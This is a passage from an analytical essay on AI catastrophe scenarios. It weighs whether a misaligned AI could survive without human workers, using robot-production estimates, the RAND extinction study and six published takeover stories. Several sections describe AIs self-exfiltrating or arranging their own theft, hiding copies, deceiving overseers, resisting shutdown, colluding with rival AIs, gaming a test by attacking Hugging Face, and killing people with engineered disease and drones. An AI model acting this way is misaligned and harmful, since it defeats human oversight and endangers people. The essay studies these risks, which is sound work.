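| A tenth of the world's car production switches to robots after two years | About 13 years |
| Half of the world's car production switches to robots after two years | A little over 4 years |

The starting figure of 10,000 is close to humanoid sales in 2025, and 50,000 is nearer to the rate in 2026. Both rates of growth are realistic for now, since shipments have recently been doubling about every six months and Bank of America's forecast comes close to doubling every year. But small industries often grow quickly for a few years and then slow down, and nobody knows whether there will be enough demand for ten million robots.

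The last two rows assume that the world makes about 90 million vehicles a year and that a converted factory makes one robot in place of each vehicle. Converting a tenth of the car industry would be no faster than doubling every year from 10,000, because output would level off at about 9 million robots a year. Converting half the industry would be much faster than either rate of doubling.

The assumption of one robot per car could be too low or too high. A car contains perhaps twenty times as much material as a humanoid, so a factory might make several robots for each car it didn't make. But humanoids need large numbers of small, precise motors and gears that car makers don't normally buy. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) bases its estimates on comparable industries, and on factory construction times and component supply, either of which could limit production.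 Two years is also fairly quick. American car makers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, but Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, begun in 1941, didn't reach peak output until 1944.

These totals include robots that have worn out. This matters less while production is growing fast, because most of the robots are new. If every robot lasted only one year, and output doubled every year from 10,000, the number of working robots would reach 100 million about a year later than the table shows. If growth then stopped, the factories would have to make 100 million robots every year to keep that number steady.

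A misaligned AI would find it very hard to do any of this in secret. In a discussion on Understanding AI, Lee considered an AI trying to build a robot army with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. In most developed countries it would need a permit for each large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. If the AI moved to a remote island, it would have to build ports and airports first, and the deliveries would attract attention. So the robots would probably have to come from companies that were building them openly for ordinary customers.

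Cotra and Lee disagree more about when growth starts than about how fast it will be. Cotra asked whether extrapolating would be right if everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing follows a predictable trend once it gets going, though he repeated his worry about repairs. Cotra, unlike Lee, thinks the trend may already have begun, because she blames robots' current limitations more on their software than on their bodies.

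### Tacit knowledge in chip factories

Even with 100 million capable robots, an AI couldn't run a chip factory if it didn't know how. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, know details such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and similar knowledge exists throughout the economy.

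Cotra has two replies. The first is that companies will already have trained AI systems to do this work, because automating it is profitable. AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of people with the right training has hampered efforts to build factories in the United States. The second is that AIs might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

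Lee doubts that automating the workers would be as profitable as Cotra expects. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and employ people mainly because machines break in ways that take specialised knowledge to fix. If he is right, the skills an AI would most need after human extinction are the ones companies would find hardest to automate beforehand.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised the further problem that chip factories are only one part of a long chain of mines, chemical plants and shipping companies, and that many of those businesses have less reason to automate unusual jobs. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs. She compares the robots to language models, which learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time because developers trained them on a very wide range of text.

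Her second reply seems stronger than her first while people are still alive, because an AI could practise in a working industry and ask for help. After an extinction, every failed attempt would use up chemicals, spare parts and working robots that the AI might not yet be able to replace. A cautious AI would therefore have reason to finish learning before it attacked anyone, which would require people to let it run their factories for years.

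### Microscopic and biological machines

The third premise of the objection allows for "something equivalent" to robots, a possibility Cotra takes seriously. She can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. In her January post, she suggests that AIs might eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that reproduce within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

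The attraction of this route is speed. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it divided every hour and never ran out of food, its descendants would weigh more than a tonne after 60 hours. The robot industry needs more than 13 doublings to reach 100 million robots, and each takes months or years because people have to build factories. A machine that could build copies of itself from air and water would not have to wait for factories.

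To keep an AI running without people, self-copying machines would also have to build and run power stations and computers, or replace them by doing the computing themselves. Nobody has made an artificial machine that comes close to doing either.

Lee accepts that enough intelligent AIs would probably find a way to survive without people, but he thinks it might take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are far from building something that flies with a bird's energy efficiency and lands on a branch. Living tissue also repairs itself, which no ordinary manufacturing process can imitate.

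Whether an AI could survive without people depends largely on how far thinking can replace experiments. In another discussion on Understanding AI, one side argued that a million fast AIs could design a rocket much faster than people could, but somebody would still have to build and test it. A simulation has to simplify the world, and only a test can show whether the simplifications were safe. The other side replied that an AI could learn from the records of past tests, and that engineers already get new skyscrapers right the first time.

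The skyscraper example shows what knowledge can do, but it supports the sceptics' case almost as strongly. Engineers can predict how a new tower will behave because their predecessors tested steel and concrete for generations and learned from buildings that fell down. No such records exist for self-copying machines that nobody has built. An AI might learn a lot from biologists' data on real cells, but it would probably still need many rounds of experiments.

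The experiments would need laboratories and helpers, so an AI taking this route would still depend on people at first. But it could end that dependence with much less warning, because the important stages of the research might take place in one building, whereas people can count robots and see factories going up. Cotra says it is hard to be confident that the probability is very low, and that she and Lee disagree on this too.

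### An AI that doesn't need to survive

The first premise of the objection assumes that the AI cares whether it keeps running. Most long-term goals would give it a reason to, since it can't work towards a goal after it has stopped. But some goals are short-term, like that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were trying to do well in a test that would soon be over. An agent like that wouldn't need power or maintenance a year later, so the prospect of losing the people who provide them wouldn't deter it from causing a disaster in pursuit of a high score.

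An AI that did want to survive might still try to kill everyone, even if it probably couldn't survive without people. Suppose, for illustration, that its developer plans to replace it, and that its chance of surviving is 1% if it does nothing and 5% if it kills everyone. Killing everyone would then give it a better chance than doing nothing. But the AI would normally have better options, such as hiding a copy of itself or making threats, that don't require destroying the industry it depends on. A desperate AI is therefore more likely to attempt a premature takeover than a premature extinction.

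It is more plausible that an AI would wrongly conclude it could survive without people. Cotra expects a period in which nobody can tell whether a self-sufficient AI population exists, because robots do most of the work and it isn't clear how replaceable the few remaining human workers are. An AI could misjudge this as easily as its makers could. It could test automated plants one at a time, but it couldn't fully test whether everything would keep running without people until they were gone. It might learn that it lacked an essential skill only when a machine broke and the one technician who understood it was dead.

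### The RAND study

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the most detailed study of how an AI could cause extinction, suggests that even an AI with no interest in its own survival would have to last for some time to do so. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published it in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to.

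They examined three means, and the results were quite different.

| Means | Finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to extinction | People are too numerous and dispersed, even for all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads |
| Engineered diseases | Possible, and the authors couldn't rule it out | Isolated communities would have to be found and killed as well |
| Very powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat | Someone would have to make a few hundred million tonnes without being stopped |

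Even an extremely deadly disease might not cause extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore have to act again after the first attack, while its power supply was failing. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgement that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

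The study concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these means: the goal of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people until it had succeeded, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. Vermeer says that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He supports research on AI safety but not a halt to AI development.

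This strengthens the objection considerably, because it now depends on what the AI can do rather than on what it wants. Even an AI that is willing to die can't finish killing people after it stops running. The greenhouse gases may be an exception, since they stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would keep heating the planet without further action. But the AI would first need to control industrial-scale chemical production for long enough to make them, and the authors thought it unclear what AI would contribute to such a plan.

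The report also gives a reason to doubt that the fourth requirement is strictly necessary. According to The Sociable, the report warns that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild. An AI could then cause extinction without killing every survivor itself. An AI that wanted to be certain could not rely on this, because it would depend on luck.

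### Control first, extinction later

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that the RAND study asked the wrong question, because people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. In 1940, German bombers forced the Netherlands to surrender by killing about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed, if that were still its goal.

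The example supports the point about numbers, but Germany had an army in the Netherlands that could occupy the country afterwards. An AI would need soldiers, police or machines to do the same, or some other way to make people obey. The argument about the order of events is more convincing. If an AI gained lasting control first, it could have people build the machines that would replace them, and would then only have to wait until it could survive without people. Cotra, too, thinks that AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

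The number of people an AI would need is uncertain. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She asked Lee about a future in which robots did nearly everything and a few thousand unskilled people did the rest, wearing cameras and earpieces so that an AI could direct them. Lee thought something like this would become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would take far more than a few thousand people. Someone has to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables, and if an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

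An AI's need for tens of millions of workers would give it a reason to keep the human species alive, but not most of its members. If it needed 30 million people, it could in principle lose the other 99.6% of the world's 8.2 billion. Even if each worker needed nine others to provide food, medicine and children, the total would be 300 million people, or less than 4% of the population.

It would be hard to kill billions of people while sparing the workers an AI needs to keep running. They live all over the world, among everyone else, and neither a disease nor a war would spare only them. Their supply chains also rely on customers, schools and governments. As long as an AI needs tens of millions of workers, controlling the existing economy would be easier than preserving a small part of it.

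This protection would weaken as an AI came to need fewer people. Cotra says it matters a lot whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand, because a few thousand could be volunteers or people it had coerced. She would like researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, work out how many people each step requires, and track the total over time. She would also watch whether robot hands improve and how quickly production grows.

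Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoids in particular. If nearly all the progress came in specialised machines, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. But he thinks cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands might be enough for an AI to survive without people, because people could redesign other machines for humanoids to use, for example by adding bigger knobs.

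If the objection is right, people could also make themselves safer by ensuring that AI still needs them. One reader of Understanding AI proposed banning robots dexterous enough to do maintenance that only people can do now. Another suggested allowing such robots as long as an on-site operator controlled them and they had no internet connection. The reply was that inspectors can detect dexterous hands much more easily than a hidden wireless link. Either rule would mean forgoing a lot of production, and a country that ignored it would gain an advantage over those that obeyed. Lee would prefer to keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure, though he admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do so.

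## Catastrophe scenarios compared step by step

Six well-known scenarios of AI catastrophe differ on when the AI stops needing people. Comparing them is a way to check the common assumption that such a catastrophe would begin with computers and end with robots.

### The six scenarios

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) outlines the oldest of these scenarios, which has four phases. Researchers build an AI that is good at improving AI, and it improves itself until it far surpasses them. It then prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it.

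In a story from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, an AI called Sable copies itself out of the company that made it and acquires money and human helpers. It then arranges the release of an engineered virus that gives many people cancer. The survivors give AI more computers to search for cures and more robots to replace lost workers, until Sable no longer needs humans.

Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month, and has two endings. In the darker one, a misaligned AI becomes a trusted adviser to the US government, builds a robot economy, reaches a deal with its Chinese rival and kills humanity in 2030.

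Two shorter scenarios come from posts on LessWrong. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin assumes that neither vastly superhuman intelligence nor microscopic self-copying machines are possible. In his scenario, an AI takes power in one country, builds robots there and then goes to war with everyone else. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) describes an AI that secretly captures the leading AI companies, persuades people to automate the economy and then kills them.

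The sixth scenario comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any malicious actor, simply by letting AI take over more and more of the work.

The table names the last physical link at each step.

| Scenario | Gaining power | Causing harm | Keeping the AI running |
|---|---|---|---|
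| Bostrom | People and connected machines, through persuasion and hacking | Microscopic robots | Microscopic robots |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | People, whom the AI pays or deceives | People or laboratory machines that release a virus | People at first, then robots |
| AI 2027 | People who trust the AI's advice | Machines that release diseases, and drones | Robots, built before the killing |
| Turchin | People, through a puppet leader or a coup | Drones and nuclear missiles | Robots, built before the war |
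| *Stuxnet, not Skynet* | People who trust the AI's advice, and no physical link when it hacks rival AIs | Drones, household robots or an automated laboratory | Robots, built before the killing |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People who delegate their work and decisions | None at first, later perhaps automated police or soldiers | People, in falling numbers, then machines |

All six AIs gain power by digital means, and most of the scenarios end with robots keeping the AI running. The middle column is more mixed. This partly supports the idea that catastrophe begins with computers and ends with robots, but only if people count as part of a digital channel. If they count as physical, the first step of every scenario includes a physical link.

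The agreement is also weaker evidence than six independent findings would be, because these writers know much of the same literature and several are replying to earlier scenarios in it. The six scenarios show how people in one field think a catastrophe might happen.

### Trust, theft and rival AIs

In AI 2027, the AI gains power without breaking out of its data centre. OpenBrain's safety researchers find evidence that the company's best model, Agent-4, is working against them, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

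Agent-5 gains its influence through office politics and lobbying. Senior officials talk to it for hours every day because its advice is so good, and it trades favours among them. It could perhaps stage an open coup by the end of 2027, but it holds off because people could probably still switch it off. Kokotajlo and his co-authors deliberately chose not to make it able to talk anyone into anything. They think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist.

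The adviser scenario is strong partly because it doesn't require an ability nobody has seen. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, the AI's effect on opinions mostly faded, but an adviser a minister consults daily would have many chances to renew its influence. Its advice would also usually work, which would give the minister a better reason to trust it than a clever argument would.

In *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, the AI also begins as an adviser to its own company, which keeps it secret to protect a commercial advantage. It then hacks the company's competitors and installs copies of itself inside their best models, so that people think they are using several independent systems. This is probably the scenario's least supported step. The post's main evidence is the damage Stuxnet did in secret, but Stuxnet hid in the equipment of one plant, while the AI would have to stay hidden for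 years in several companies whose staff study these models for a living. The post offers an alternative in which the companies' AIs all turn against people independently, or bribe one another to join a coup.

One reader objected that without a single AI or coalition in control, a well-behaved AI could stop a misaligned one. The reader also argued that people could prevent the killing by keeping control of robot factories, drones and laboratories, however intelligent the AI became. This seems right, but in the scenario people give up that control because automation is profitable, so they would have to keep it despite commercial pressure.

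AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two assumptions of AI 2027, so that three American companies are only a month apart and Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down. Agent-4 considers copying its own parameters out of OpenBrain but keeps this as a last resort, since it would have little computing power, no excuse if caught, and no powerful allies. It lets Chinese hackers steal it instead.

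The theft gives Agent-4 an ally in the Chinese company's own AI. Before the company freezes its copies, Agent-4 sends others to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world. Later it has its parameters published and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. Any government with enough computers can then run it, and no single company can switch it off.

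This escape is described in more detail than those in most scenarios, and it answers the objection that a stolen copy would have nowhere to run. It also shows that a rival AI isn't necessarily a safeguard, because two misaligned systems may have more to gain from cooperating than from exposing each other. The escape depends heavily on the theft going unnoticed, which would be much easier for an AI that handled the company's security, as Agent-4 does, than for an outsider.

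Sable makes the opposite choice and escapes early. This is plausible in Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario because Sable quickly becomes far more capable than its makers realise. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate between Cotra and Lee, objected in a review of the book that its argument depends on such a sudden jump, which Yudkowsky and Soares do little to defend. If AI improves more gradually, people could learn from the failed escapes of weaker systems. The break-ins of 2026 were arguably such lessons, although it isn't clear that companies will learn enough from them.

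### Robots before the killing

Turchin argues that an AI needs robots, or something equivalent, only if it wants to rule a world without people. Without robots, it could still kill everyone and itself, or rule the world by keeping people alive and making them work.

This explains why the AI in AI 2027, Turchin's post and *Stuxnet, not Skynet* has its robots before it attacks, so that it never has to survive on machines that can't yet maintain themselves. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* calls automating the economy the hard part and treats the killing as comparatively easy, whereas fiction and public debate usually dwell on the weapons.

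One reader of the post pointed out that the AI could automate less. It would need computers, transport, mining and weapons, but it could ignore food, medicine and films. People might even be glad to keep the pleasanter work. But this reduces the task less than it seems to, because the AI would still need the chip industry, which is probably the hardest to automate.

Turchin's AI has to do this work faster and with more at stake. He suggests that building the robots might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and that the result would have to rival the whole world economy. If the captured country began with 15% of the world's output, its economy would have to grow almost sevenfold in a year, doubling about every four and a half months. This understates the growth needed, because it treats the country's existing industry as if robots already ran it.

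The AI would also have to hide the construction, since other countries could bomb it before it was ready. Turchin says this could be difficult and suggests building underground. Lee's objection that officials and workers would notice secret robot factories is weaker here because the AI already controls the government. But satellites and foreign spies would still see the mines, power stations and deliveries. A country that built robots openly, as China is doing, would attract less suspicion than one that tried to hide them.

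Turchin also considers why an AI that could capture one country wouldn't capture them all in the same way. He answers that different countries might need different methods, such as a secret adviser in a dictatorship and a puppet candidate in a democracy, and that these would be hard to coordinate in many places at once. The resulting delay would give other AIs time to take countries of their own. His scenario could then end in a stand-off between two or more AIs, with people still alive.

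The main difficulty in AI 2027 is speed. Secrecy matters less because the American and Chinese governments both support the robot economy as it grows from 2028 to 2030. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus doubts that car factories could easily switch to making robots in large numbers. The calculation in the previous section partly supports him. Even if half of the world's car industry converted after two years, it would take a little over four years to make 100 million robots. An AI might need fewer robots or find a faster way to build them, but the scenario works only if at least one of these is true.

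Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates two kinds of delay that sceptics expect. One slows AI progress, for example through a shortage of computing power, and the other slows AI's effect on the economy, through regulation and the time it takes to build factories. The second delay could be long even if the first were short, so an AI could be far more intelligent than any person by 2028, as in AI 2027, and still have to wait for factories to be built.

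The Sable story reverses the order, since the virus comes before most of the robots. Illness creates a shortage of workers and people respond by installing machines, so an attack that kills some people can speed up automation. It could also slow automation down, because the engineers and factory workers who would build the robots fall ill too. Sable would have to make enough people ill to create demand for robots while leaving enough healthy workers to build them.

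### How people die in the scenarios

Bostrom's outline has the most exotic weapons, microscopic machines. They would explain how an AI could kill everyone at once, but nobody has built anything like them. Turchin points out that they would let an AI do five things: stay hidden, strike everywhere at once, do without people, build its forces within weeks and run its own thinking on better hardware. Without them, the AI would need a separate way to do each.

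He also objects that many people think both microscopic factories and superintelligence are unlikely, and the combination even less likely. A superintelligence would be more likely to invent such factories, so the two are not independent. But his main point, that a scenario needing neither will convince more people, still stands. Bostrom offered his details as an illustration and expected a superintelligence to find a better plan than any he could think of. That may be true, but it makes the plan hard to criticise, because refuting one version does not refute the unknown better one.

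Kokotajlo and his co-authors face the same problem, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They handle it differently by describing a specific plan, and say that a story which stopped at "it would find a way" would lose much of its value. A specific plan is more likely to be wrong in its details, but critics can check it.

In Turchin's scenario, the AI uses a combination of diseases, nuclear weapons and drones. AI 2027 also ends with disease, followed by drones that kill the survivors. RAND found that even a very deadly disease would leave isolated communities alive, which helps explain why both scenarios include drones. Disease can kill billions of people without robots, but the AI needs machines to find the last few thousand. In these scenarios, the AI also needs robots to keep itself running.

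A reader of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* proposed a version without weapons. AIs come to run the world's food production, energy and transport because automated regions outcompete the others. The AIs then sabotage those systems, and most people starve, freeze or go without medicine. In each case the last physical link is a connected machine, so this is the most digital version. The reader thought the survivors would be too weak to threaten the AIs, which therefore wouldn't need to kill them. The result would be mass death and an AI takeover, but not extinction.

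The AI might also kill people without targeting them, as in Bostrom's book, where its construction projects could destroy their habitat. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* makes a similar comparison with chimpanzees, whose numbers it says have fallen by 80% in about a century, mainly through habitat destruction, poaching and disease, although killing them is illegal. So a more powerful species can nearly wipe out another without planning to. But the chimpanzees' decline took a century, and people are better than chimpanzees at noticing what is happening and organising against it.

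Another reader thought the post was weak in explaining why an AI already in control would kill anyone, since it would have no overwhelming reason to. This objection applies to most of the scenarios in which the AI has robots before it kills people, because by the time it can survive without people, they can no longer do much to stop it. Its motive then has to be that people use land and energy it wants, or that it prefers to remove even a small risk.

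### Control that people hand over

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over governments and companies without any AI seizing power. These institutions currently have to take some account of what people want because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers, voters and soldiers. As AI does more of the work, institutions need people less, and people's votes and purchases influence them less. A state that no longer relies on its citizens' taxes can ignore them without losing revenue, and if it also has automated security forces, it doesn't depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

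These losses reinforce one another. A company that replaces its workers with AI can earn more and spend some of it on lobbying, while the workers it dismissed have less to spend on resisting. Each decision can be reasonable on its own, because each firm or ministry hands work to AI in response to its competitors doing the same. The misalignment develops in institutions as well as in individual models.

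This scenario differs from the pattern in two ways. People's loss of power is itself the harm, so the harm has no separate starting point and may involve no physical link at all. People also keep maintaining the machines for as long as the machines depend on them. Chin describes a possible physical consequence in which people who lose their jobs can't afford what they need to survive. The immediate cause of death would be ordinary poverty, even though the economy might be producing more than ever.

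Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks it unrealistic that a society would slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In his view, people respond to what they think a technology will do as well as to what it actually does, much as a false rumour of bankruptcy can bring down a sound bank. Fear of AI could therefore cause a major social conflict, a break he calls a "social singularity", before the technology itself had changed much.

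He makes the same criticism of a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption slowly accumulate until society collapses. Her scenario also doesn't require any AI to take control. The damage comes from many separate failures that together weaken institutions.

Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, and the protests and political arguments over AI in 2026 suggest that some already do. But resistance doesn't always reduce an AI's influence. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, people organised to get it back, and Jedlička lists attachment among the social forces that could change the course of events. His objection makes an unopposed decline seem less likely, but it doesn't show that people would win.

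The claim that disempowerment would be permanent is the least supported part of *Gradual Disempowerment*. People have handed much of their work to machines and institutions before, and have sometimes taken it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that delegation could gradually reduce human influence but point out that this alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment. The scenario also needs a reason why people could no longer replace the systems or revise the arrangement. One possible reason is that automated security forces could stop people from taking control back. In that case, robots would matter at the end of this scenario as well.

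### From one step to a whole chain

In a paper dated 8 October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki use failure-mode analysis to break a catastrophe into the steps that would have to happen and the safeguards that would have to fail, without estimating how likely any of it is. Their central rule is that evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the whole pathway. For example, it is much easier to show that a failure can spread than to show that humanity could never recover from it.

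The rule matters because the evidence for the table's three columns is uneven. By late 2026 there were documented cases of AI agents breaking into networks, deceiving people and hiring them, but none of an AI causing mass death or of machines running an industry without people. The Hugging Face attack may be a reason to think the AI 2027 scenario has become more likely, but only because one of its steps has.

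Suppose an AI had a 50% chance of gaining enough power, a 20% chance of then being able to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of surviving afterwards. The chance of all three would be:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%

New evidence that made the first step certain would only double the total probability, to 2%, while evidence that raised the other two steps to 50% each would increase it to 12.5%. These numbers are invented, but by the same reasoning, we may learn less about the overall risk from another successful break-in than from a factory that runs for a month with nobody inside.

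Marcus applies this kind of arithmetic to AI 2027. He supposes that the scenario depends on eight independent developments and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion, which he says is far lower than his chance of being hit by an asteroid.

The total depends almost entirely on the 5% assigned to each development. At 50% each, it would be about 0.4%, and at 90% each, about 43%. The developments also aren't independent. An AI that does research better than people would make most of the later technical steps more likely, so multiplying the separate probabilities gives too low a figure. Marcus also wrote before the release of GPT-5, when agents were much less capable than the ones that broke into real companies in 2026.

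His better argument is that a tightly scheduled story probably puts the catastrophe too early, because a delay in any step pushes back every later one. He accepts that AI as capable as people could arrive within ten years. AI Futures Project now says that when AI 2027 came out, its team saw 2027 as the most likely single year for superhuman AI, not the middle of its range, and that events could unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035. A delay of several years would be very valuable if people used it to improve safeguards, but it wouldn't show that the later steps were impossible.

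Looking at a single chain of steps can also make catastrophe seem less likely than it is. Sienicki and Sienicki note that blocking one essential step reduces the risk from that pathway but leaves alternatives open. Stopping AIs from copying themselves to rented servers, for example, would hinder Sable much more than Agent-5, which never needed to leave its data centre. The chance of some catastrophe is therefore higher than the chance of the most likely scenario, though nobody knows by how much.

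### What 272 experts ranked

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 about risks rather than complete scenarios. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those within their expertise. The experts estimated the chance that each risk would have catastrophic results by 2030, first if governments and companies took no new measures and then if they took practical, cost-effective ones.

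The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical measures | Channels it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Hacking, persuasion, weapons design and self-copying together |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Hacking, autonomous weapons and disease together |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | None in particular |
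| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | None in particular |
| False information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% | People who act on false beliefs |

The experts rated misalignment separately, at about 17% without new measures and 9% with them. These figures are much higher than most estimates of extinction, partly because the study used a much lower threshold. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to something like democracy, so the botnet that Amodei warned about could qualify without killing anyone.

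The ranking provides little evidence about whether digital or physical channels are more dangerous. The category of weapons and cyberattacks includes both computer viruses and killer drones, and it covers deliberate use by people. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. Two experts could both have answered 20%, one thinking of a stock-market crash and the other of a pandemic.

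The industry ratings measure how badly experts think each sector might suffer, not which sector an AI might use to hurt people elsewhere. Experts considered information, national security and finance the most exposed of 14 sectors, and rated agriculture and manufacturing lower. This doesn't show that they expect harm to come through computers rather than machines. In the scenarios where robots come before the killing, for example, manufacturing does extremely well until then.
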